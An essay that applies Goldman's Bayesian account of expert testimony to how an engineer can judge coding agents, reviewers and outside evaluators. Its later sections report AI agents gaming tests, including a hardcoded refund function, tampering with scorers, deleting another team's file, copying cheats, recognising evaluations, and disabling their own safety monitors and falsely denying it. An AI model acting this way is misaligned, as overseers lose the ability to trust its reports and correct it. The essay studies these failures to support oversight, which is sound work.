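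A company with enough old locks could also estimate the two rates in the odds formula. Suppose a specialist has sorted 20 of them into ten sound and ten faulty, and the agent convincingly defends nine of the sound ones and one of the faulty ones. If these rates were exact, a convincing defence would multiply the engineer's odds by nine and raise her confidence from 95% to about 99.4%. But with only ten faulty locks in the sample, the agent's true rate of defending faulty locks could be almost 40%, which would leave her just below the 98% she needs. The agent is also more likely to defend a fault in its new scheme than one in an old lock, because it already missed that fault when writing the code.

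Cross-examination can't rule out that some timing of retries will charge a customer twice. It covers only the timings that the engineer or the agent brings up, and she may not recognise a bad answer. Suppose she asks what happens if a server crashes after charging a card but before recording the charge. The agent replies that the database automatically undoes any unfinished transaction, so no half-completed payment is left behind. This is true of the company's database, but the bank doesn't undo its charge. The next retry will find no record of the charge in the database and will charge the card again. A specialist would probably object immediately. The engineer might find the mistake by asking which charges the bank would have on record after the crash. Otherwise, the answer will sound as good to her as a correct one.

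## Whether agreement and credentials add evidence

An engineer who can't judge an agent's answers about a lock in its code can ask another agent to review the code. A review takes minutes and costs little, and the reviewer's approval will probably make her more confident. Monperrus proposes requiring several different agents to agree before a change is merged. The engineer can also check whether the coding agent's developer or an outside evaluator has approved the agent itself. Some of these opinions may only repeat one she already has.

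### When a second opinion counts

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out what another opinion is worth. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a change is sound, and $X$ the event that reviewer X approves it. When X approves, the engineer should multiply her odds on $H$ by the likelihood ratio

$\dfrac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)}$

If reviewer Y approves as well, she should multiply them by the ratio for both approvals together, which splits into two factors:

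$\dfrac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \neg H)} = \dfrac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \dfrac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$

The right-hand factor is Y's entire contribution. It compares how often Y approves the sound changes that X has approved with how often Y approves the faulty ones. If the two rates are equal, the factor is 1 and her odds don't change.

If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, Y's approval adds no evidence once the non-expert knows X's. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. This is true whether Y agrees 40% of the time, 80%, or always, as a guru's follower does. Y can be reliable and still add no evidence, since someone who repeats everything X says is exactly as reliable as X.

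When a second judge, Y, agrees with a first judge, X, the agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman calls this partial conditional independence. Two judges are fully conditionally independent when, given the truth, knowing one's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. Goldman describes two ways Y could meet the weaker condition. Y might reach a verdict without relying on X, as when two witnesses each saw the same event. Or Y might start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. So a reviewing agent can read the coding agent's explanation and still be useful, as long as it would probably have noticed if the explanation were wrong.

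### Reviewing the payments fix

Suppose the engineer hasn't yet tried the new locking scheme on live traffic. Allowing for hidden defects in the agent's record, she puts the odds that the scheme is sound at 7 to 3, or 70%. She gives it to a reviewing agent, X, that approves 90% of sound changes and 30% of faulty ones. X approves, so her odds triple to 7 to 1, which is 87.5%. She then tries another reviewer, Y, which approves too:

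| Reviewer Y | Sound changes Y approves after X has | Faulty changes Y approves after X has | Odds after both approve | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as X and independent of it | 90% | 30% | 21 to 1 | 95.5% |
| Partly dependent on X | 95% | 70% | 9.5 to 1 | 90.5% |
| A copy of X | 100% | 100% | 7 to 1 | 87.5% |

She would see the same two approvals in all three cases. Testing Y alone wouldn't tell her which case she was in either, because all three versions of Y could approve 90% of sound changes and 30% of faulty ones when working without X.

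A reviewer's rejection can be substantial evidence even when its approval adds little. If the partly dependent reviewer rejects the scheme after X has approved it, her confidence falls from 87.5% to about 54%. The reviewer would reject about 8% of the changes that X approves. It may also identify a fault that she can confirm herself, so it may well be worth running even if its approval raises her confidence by only three percentage points.

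Piling up approvals has a limit, however. Suppose all the available reviewers miss the same share $b$ of faulty changes. Then however many of them approve, her odds can't rise above

$\dfrac{7/3}{b}$

If $b$ is 20%, the odds can never exceed about 11.7 to 1, or 92%. She needs 98% before skipping the outside specialist, which would require the shared blind spot to cover less than 5% of faulty changes. Three approvals would be enough if the reviewers were independent and as good as X.

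An agent's output varies from run to run, so a fresh session of the same model may catch a fault that the last one missed by chance, but it won't catch a fault that the model always misses. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that both kinds of miss are common, since the agent succeeded only sometimes on some tasks and never on others.

Goldman concludes that a smaller group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. He would not trust creation scientists over evolutionary biologists even if the biologists were outnumbered, because he thinks the creationists depend more on their movement's leaders. In the payments case, approvals from five copies of X count as only one, so the engineer should be 87.5% confident in the scheme. If a human specialist who rejects 90% of faulty schemes and 5% of sound ones then rejects this one, that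 confidence should fall to 28%, even though the vote is five to one in favour.

### Followers who choose whom to follow

Philosophers disagree about how widely Goldman's result applies. Alves and Posselt survey the dispute in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that the principle behind Goldman's result is not true in general. He says that Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples of gurus and rumours aren't convincing.

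The principle looks weakest where followers have chosen their leader carefully. Suppose the engineer doesn't know whether X is the good reviewer described above or a useless one that approves 90% of everything. If she thinks the two equally likely, X's approval raises her confidence from 70% to only about 78%. She then learns that a careful colleague, who tested X on known faults and would never have followed a useless reviewer, now accepts whatever X says about locks. He hasn't looked at the new scheme, but she can infer from his agreement that X is good, so her confidence should rise to the full 87.5%.

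Goldman's formula can accommodate this case. X is more likely to be the useless reviewer if it has approved a faulty scheme than if it has approved a sound one, and the colleague wouldn't follow a useless reviewer. So, given what the engineer knows, the colleague is more likely to agree with X when the scheme is sound, which means he isn't a non-discriminating reflector. But she should count his judgment of X only once. If ten other people copied his choice of reviewer without testing X themselves, their agreement would add no further evidence.

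Coady gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers, but uses economists' work on information cascades to show an important truth in Goldman's principle. In a cascade, people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose. After a few identical choices, everyone else can rationally ignore their own evidence and make the same choice, so the later choices carry no information. This could happen if several agents review a change in the same comment thread. The engineer can avoid it by having each agent finish its review before it sees the others.

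Jennifer Lackey objected in "Disagreement and Belief Dependence" (2013) that it is hard to say what kind of dependence would make an extra opinion worthless. People who learn something from the same source may still judge the source for themselves and watch for signs of error, and then their agreement adds evidence. Somebody who would repeat anything a guru said is hardly a competent judge, so we can discount that opinion without appealing to dependence.

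This reply works well for human followers but doesn't fit copies of a software agent. A copy of X is as competent as X and would be a useful reviewer if X had never looked at the change. The only reason its approval adds no evidence is that X has already approved the change.

Barnett responds to the difficulty by asking what someone should have expected in advance. If two thinkers were certain to reach the same conclusion, their shared belief gives only as much evidence as one of their beliefs alone. This explains why a copy's agreement adds no evidence, without any theory of how beliefs depend on each other. When reviewers agree often but not always, the engineer can't tell from the frequency of agreement alone whether they are independent, because two excellent reviewers agree most of the time simply by usually being right. She has to look at the cases where one of them was wrong.

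She usually has to decide before she has that evidence. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat one expert's opinion as irrelevant to another's until we have a reason not to, which would let novices just count how many experts agree. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties, even if they have never influenced each other, and that novices can know this. His reply applies even more strongly to language models, because developers train them on much of the same public text and code. Without evidence to the contrary, she should assume that two reviewing agents are partly dependent.

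### How often reviewers fail together

In the 1970s and 1980s, some software engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. If the versions failed independently, the majority would almost never be wrong. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

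Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent.

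The students hadn't copied each other. Some inputs were simply harder than others, so people who worked separately went wrong in the same places. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given the mathematics a year earlier. Applied to reviewers, let $p$ be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular fault. If $p$ varies from fault to fault, the chance that two unconnected reviewers both miss a randomly chosen fault is

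$P(\text{both miss}) = \bar{p}^{\,2} + \operatorname{Var}(p)$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average chance of a miss. Full independence would give $\bar{p}^{\,2}$ alone.

Suppose half of all locking faults are obvious and reviewers miss 5% of them, while the other half are subtle and reviewers miss 55%. The average miss rate is still 30%, but two reviewers will both miss about 15% of faults, instead of the 9% expected if their errors were independent. After two approvals, the engineer's confidence should be about 92.5%, not the 95.5% in the table. So she shouldn't expect full independence even from two human specialists who have never met.

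Language models seem to share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more of the same mistakes. More worryingly for a supervisor, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

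In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models got more capable. These studies used models that are now old, and choosing between four answers is very different from reviewing a lock. The engineer can't work out from their figures whether her second reviewer would approve 50% or 80% of the faulty changes that got past the first. But the figures are a strong reason not to assume that agents from two suppliers will give her independent opinions.

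#### Models that prefer their own work

A model reviewing its own code may also rate it too highly. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models tended to score their own summaries above those of people and other models, even when human readers thought them equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

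The stronger models Hong tested in November 2026 still preferred their own output to better human work. Hong didn't measure how often a model approves its own broken locks. But if, for example, X approves 98% of sound changes and 55% of faulty ones when its own model family wrote them, its approval should raise the engineer's confidence that a change is sound from 70% to about 81%, instead of 87.5%.

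#### Critics that leave the work to each other

Adding reviewers can also make each of them less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examines why teams of agents working on software and consulting tasks can behave less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Having the agents criticise each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

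The debate experiments described earlier gave better results, perhaps because the critic had one job and a judge decided afterwards. If so, the engineer should give each reviewer sole responsibility for one question, such as whether a second request can get in after the lock expires, and shouldn't tell it that three others will be looking too.

#### Measuring the overlap

A company can measure how dependent its reviewers are without understanding how they work. It could have X and Y review 20 old changes that later turned out to be faulty. Suppose each approves six of the 20. If their mistakes were independent, they would share about two. If they share five, Y approves roughly 83% of the faulty changes that X approves, and Y's approval of a new change would raise the engineer's confidence only from 87.5% to about 88%.

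This kind of test can change which reviewer she should choose. Suppose another agent, Z, misses half of all faults on its own, which makes it clearly worse than Y. If Z approves 90% of sound changes and its mistakes are independent of X's, approvals from X and Z would make her 92.6% confident, compared with 90.5% for X and the partly dependent reviewer in the table. A mediocre tool of another type, such as a program that searches mechanically for missing locks, may therefore be a better second reviewer than another excellent language model.

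Twenty changes is a small sample, and the old faults in it are ones that somebody eventually found. If some faults escape every reviewer and specialist, they won't be in the sample, so the company will probably underestimate the overlap.

### What certifies a coding agent

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement and points out that courts rely on agreement too. Under the test that governed American courts from 1923 to 1993, judges admitted a scientific expert's testimony only if the method behind it was generally accepted in its field. Since then, judges have weighed general acceptance together with other criteria, including whether other scientists have reviewed the work.

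Three kinds of document serve partly as credentials for coding agents. Developers publish reports on the abilities and risks of their own models. Outside evaluators test the models or review the developers' reports. Companies that buy software often ask suppliers to meet procurement standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. An auditor who certifies a supplier under that standard has examined its policies and records. The audit can show that someone at the supplier is responsible for handling faults, but it doesn't measure how often the agent's locks fail.

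A developer knows its model better than anyone else, but it also sells the model. An outside evaluator's approval of the developer's report adds evidence only if the evaluator would probably have objected to a bad report. Here the developer corresponds to reviewer X and the evaluator to reviewer Y.

METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed no significant risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions. METR read the public and unredacted drafts and asked for further evidence in writing and in conversation, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. This resembles Goldman's second route to independence, in which one person starts from another's reasons and looks for objections. The review is less independent than a separate investigation because Anthropic supplied most of the evidence and decided which claims to make.

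The results suggest that METR does more than repeat Anthropic's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's agreement would be weaker evidence if it never disagreed. Still, it has mostly disagreed with parts of the case and has accepted the main conclusion each time. Readers should expect this pattern if the risk really was low, but also if METR is reluctant to reject a whole report.

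### Access and publication in late 2026

Evaluators are more likely to notice problems when they can see more, and readers learn more when evaluators can publish more of what they find. Evaluators used to test models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most serious risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. The problems behind an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model couldn't have caught them.

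Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October 2026 that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team has six members, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. The company can still require the removal of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

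A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each has its own terms, and two have described theirs in some detail: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
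|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Certain sensitive or non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
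| What the evaluator can disclose about these limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

Anthropic gives METR wider access than OpenAI gives either of these assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic, Sydney Von Arx, who says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks conversations with staff matter because they show outsiders what they have missed. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships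 over time.

Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can talk to OpenAI employees but can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. Apollo can report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

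Even when an evaluator has wide access, outsiders may not see the evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check METR's interpretation against the alternatives, so they have to trust its judgment on difficult questions as well as its honesty.

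Developers can also decline to be evaluated. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic didn't let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. If developers can choose who evaluates each model, a favourable evaluation is weaker evidence than it would be if every model had to take the same tests.

Most of these assessments concern catastrophic risks, deception and loss of control, so they are only indirectly relevant to the payments service. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and gaming of checks. If those tests are good, the engineer has more reason to believe an agent that reports a clean test run, but they don't show whether the agent understands what happens when a lock expires.

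### Tests that an agent can recognise

A test can also mislead the evaluator if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call the ability to detect tests "evaluation awareness". Even a system without anything like human cunning can behave differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution only then, so the cars passed in the laboratory but polluted far more on the road.

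METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed with the company mainly about evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. METR thought this might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looked for signs that the model would act against its developer's intentions. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

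Suppose a test catches 90% of misbehaving agents that don't recognise it, and well-behaved agents always pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that an agent is well behaved by ten. But if half of the misbehaving agents recognise the test and behave well during it, 55% of misbehaving agents will pass, and a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.8. Running 20 similar tests wouldn't help much if the same agents recognise all of them, because passing every test could at most double the original odds. Many reviewers with a shared blind spot can't make the engineer certain about a lock for the same reason.

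A supervisor has one advantage over a professional evaluator because she has real work to assign. An old job from the company's files, given to the agent with the usual instructions and in the usual environment, will look much more like ordinary work than a standard benchmark does. It may still contain clues that it is a test, such as dates from two years ago or a bank connection that never responds. She can also check a random sample of the agent's real jobs after it has finished them, since nothing about those jobs could have marked them as tests.

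### Who judges the evaluators

An engineer who relies on METR's opinion of an agent needs a reason to think METR is competent and independent. If her reason is someone else's opinion of METR, she needs a reason to think that person is competent and independent too.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties, Gyges argues, would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

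In Goldman's terms, the worry is that METR and Anthropic might make the same mistake because they share friends, assumptions and ways of thinking. Avoiding financial ties wouldn't prevent this. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but like-minded groups could still overlook the same problem. Gyges's argument is a good reason to also want evaluators from outside the same circle. METR's opinion still has some value, because its public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence of at least partial independence.

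Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can and explain how they analysed it, so that people have to take less on trust. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could reach their own view on the hard questions. It would then be easier to tell which evaluators were competent, and harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra admits that transparency will never be complete. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, described its methods but didn't include the prompts or the code.

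The engineer couldn't assess most of that evidence herself. She would still benefit from it because people with different loyalties could assess it, and a mistake is often easier to understand once someone has pointed it out. Heavy redaction removes much of this benefit because outside critics can't find mistakes in evidence they haven't seen.

Someone who knows nothing about AI safety can still assess some facts about an evaluation. Transluce plans to list what it asked OpenAI for and what OpenAI refused, and to document how its working conditions compare with AEF-1, a published standard for evaluators. If an assessor asked for ten sets of records and received four, a reader may not know whether the missing six mattered, but she can treat the conclusion with more caution and ask the assessor why it wanted them.

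A company can also test the reviewers it hires on faults it has planted. Suppose the payments team sends a specialist firm 30 locking changes, ten of which contain faults that an earlier specialist wrote on purpose. If the firm finds nine of the ten, the engineer has evidence of its skill that doesn't depend on its reputation or on another evaluator's opinion of it. She relies on the earlier specialist's word only that the planted faults are real, and she could check that herself by watching each one cause a double charge on a test server. The test doesn't measure how well the firm finds kinds of faults that the earlier specialist didn't think of.

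## Whether an agent's incentives can be judged from outside

An expert's interests are attractive evidence for a novice because discovering them often takes no special knowledge. Goldman notes that they are often among the easier relevant facts for a novice to learn. A patient who can't follow a medical trial can still read who sponsored it, and someone who doesn't understand AI can still see why METR's social ties to AI companies might affect its judgment.

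His main example is a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies.

Suppose both groups had studied equally good drugs and the nonprofits' conclusions were all correct. Then 38 of every 100 company reports should have been unfavourable, but only five were. That would make 33 of the other 95 too favourable, or about one in three. The real proportion may be lower, because companies have good reason to pay for studies of the drugs they think most promising. A reader who knows nothing about cancer can work this out, but would need a specialist to find out how much the two groups' drugs differed.

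Goldman points out that interests can also distort sincere opinions, so the researchers need not have lied. For example, someone who earns a living testifying for the defence has a reputation to protect in every case, and may come to believe whatever protects it.

Goldman uses evidence of bias only to compare experts. If a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the rival, and no other evidence about either, she should trust the rival more. She still wouldn't know whether the rival is any good, and often both experts have something to gain.

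A bias is harder to notice when a whole field shares it. Researchers may habitually exaggerate their evidence to attract funding, or apply lax standards because they are competing with neighbouring fields. Two members of such a field will look equally unbiased to a novice, and asking a third won't reveal the bias.

### What an agent stands to gain

A coding agent has no salary and doesn't need a good reference from the payments company, but its developer has interests that the engineer can easily list. The developer wants her to renew her subscription and use the agent more. If it charges by the amount of text the agent produces, it earns more when the agent uses a longer method than necessary. But it would lose customers if its agents became known for faulty locks. She can't work out from these interests how carefully the agent will handle a lock that expires.

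A drug company's money can influence a researcher who hopes for another grant, but a developer's interests affect an agent mainly through training. Training can produce behaviour the developer never wanted. For example, an agent might delete a customer's files even though its developer doesn't profit from it. So the engineer needs to know what the training rewarded. According to *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a LessWrong post, an agent may appear to pursue the goal in the user's prompt, but training selected its behaviour for scoring well with graders.

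An agent can score well by passing automatic checks or by pleasing the user. One with a strong tendency to please might praise an engineer's bad idea for a lock, and Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. An agent can have either tendency without wanting anything. Similarly, a juror has reason to discount the testimony of Goldman's sincere but biased witness, even though the witness doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

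### How training can teach an agent to game a check

Gaming a check means satisfying a test or grader without doing what its designers wanted to measure. It is also called reward hacking. Suppose an agent has to write a function that calculates refunds after a 10% cancellation fee. The only test checks that an $80 order gives a refund of $72. This code passes:

```python
def refund(price):
    if price == 80:
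        return 72
    return price
```

Customers who cancel an order at any other price get all their money back. The engineer could discover the trick by trying a $50 order, or by noticing that the code contains the exact number used in the test.

Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. NIST, the US government's standards agency, says developers have to design these tasks carefully so that models don't settle on unintended solutions with high rewards. If $h$ attempts pass honestly and $g$ pass by gaming the check, and all of them receive the same reward, the share of rewarded attempts that involved gaming is

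$\dfrac{g}{h + g}$

Suppose that in 100 attempts at an easy task, 45 pass honestly and five pass by gaming. Then 10% of the rewarded attempts are gamed. If only one attempt passes honestly on a much harder task and five still pass by gaming, the share is 83%. Training on the harder task would mostly reinforce gaming unless the developer could detect it.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared ways of detecting gaming. They gave agents programming problems in an environment where the agents could easily write the test answers into the code or edit the test files. They looked for gaming with hidden tests, AI judges and a program that detected edited test files, and checked these methods against human review. The AI judges were highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. The engineer could therefore ask another model to look for gaming. A lock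 that behaves properly only when the bank answers quickly would be less clear, since it might be an honest mistake.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often agents cheat. Gray Swan has published cheating rates for 20 models, where the rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

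| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly to include tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

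The small differences may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate might be close to Gemini 4 Neon's. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 4% and 60%.

The table also shows that a developer's commercial interests reveal little about its agents. Google had much the same reasons to please its customers when it released Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon, but one model cheated almost eight times as often as the other. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between two versions. An engineer who judged these agents by their developer would have missed most of the variation.

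Gray Swan has interests too. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, possibly including the companies it ranks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models hold the top four places. The company says it pays for its public tests itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest. It is also developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, yet it published a result in which an Nvidia model did worst at resisting instructions hidden in its input. That is some evidence of independence, but an outsider can't use it to determine whether the cheating rates are right, so it is sensible to want a second tester with different customers.

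### Tasks that an honest agent cannot pass

Someone usually has to decide whether an agent's shortcut counts as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the instructions. No program that followed the instructions could pass, so every pass was evidence of a shortcut, and leading models often passed.

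The engineer could try this on her own agent without understanding locks. She might ask for a refund function with a 20% fee, which should return $64 for an $80 order, and supply a test that passes only if the function returns $72. An agent could reasonably assume that the instructions were out of date, so she should state that they take priority over the test and that the agent should report any conflict. If it reports the conflict, it has followed her instructions, but if it returns code that passes the test, it has put the test ahead of them. One result proves little, but she can write ten of these tasks in an afternoon.

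Very hard tasks also give agents an incentive to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that measured success. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the agent can find an honest solution. If so, a low rate of cheating on ordinary jobs is least informative about the jobs that are hardest for the agent, which may also be the ones the engineer can't judge.

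In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning contained an explicit rationale, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests that models often present a shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. Someone who read the reasoning would therefore have found a reason for suspicion in many cases, but the other 28% of episodes contained no such rationale.

Britain's AISI found cheating in a different field when it tested the hacking ability of five leading models, with rules about what they could do. All five broke the rules in some runs, and when testers asked about it afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI used an AI monitor to find the violations and treats its rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some. So the engineer shouldn't treat an agent's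 own account of whether it cheated as an independent check.

### How much depends on the instructions

A sentence in an agent's instructions can change how likely the agent is to cheat, whereas a human expert's financial interests usually stay the same from one client to the next.

Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges, each under three sets of instructions, and had all 1,518 attempts audited individually (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026). When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 33.0% of attempts involved it. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when given anti-cheating instructions. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure, so a supervisor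 who forbids one shortcut should watch for others.

Other agents can also influence how often an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated too.

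Rejecting the cheat didn't help much. Most agents copied a cheat labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen only an empty record.

These results matter to a team that keeps all its agents' attempts in a shared folder. Suppose one agent fakes a passing test for the payments service, a reviewer catches it, and the rejected version stays in the folder with a comment explaining what was wrong. A human colleague would probably take the comment as a warning, but an agent might imitate the rejected code. The team should therefore remove that code from whatever the next agent reads.

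### Incidents at OpenAI

Agents have behaved similarly during real work. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. One switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. The other removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI's agents had also started programs without any monitoring on several other occasions, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

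OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet, and it hasn't determined whether the agents followed their instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. The agent that switched off the alerts had instructions not to send messages on the company's chat app, so it may have taken them too literally, but that wouldn't explain the other agent's false denial.

The company that trained these models could study them far more closely than any customer, but it couldn't tell why they behaved as they did. An engineer at a payments company is very unlikely to do better by looking at her own agent's behaviour, but she may not need to. If the agent says that monitoring is on, she can look at the monitor, and she should do this whether she fears that the agent is disobedient or too obedient.

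OpenAI had an interest in making its agents look safe, which makes its admissions more credible than its reassurances. MIRI, by contrast, is an institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), it reports that agents often write test answers into their code, sometimes even when they mention in their reasoning that they were told not to. Bias could explain why MIRI emphasises these cases, but it can't easily explain why OpenAI also reports that agents misbehave. The two could still disagree about how often this happens.

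### Choosing an agent and judging a change

Suppose the payments engineer can choose among three agents, and Gray Swan's cheating rates apply to locks. Suppose also that each agent's honest attempts are sound 95% of the time, and that a lock is never sound if the agent cheated. Then she can expect about 94% of GPT-6.2 Astra's locks to be sound, 91% of Claude Fable 5.2's and 35% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. She can rule out Gemini 3.8 Flash without knowing anything about locks.

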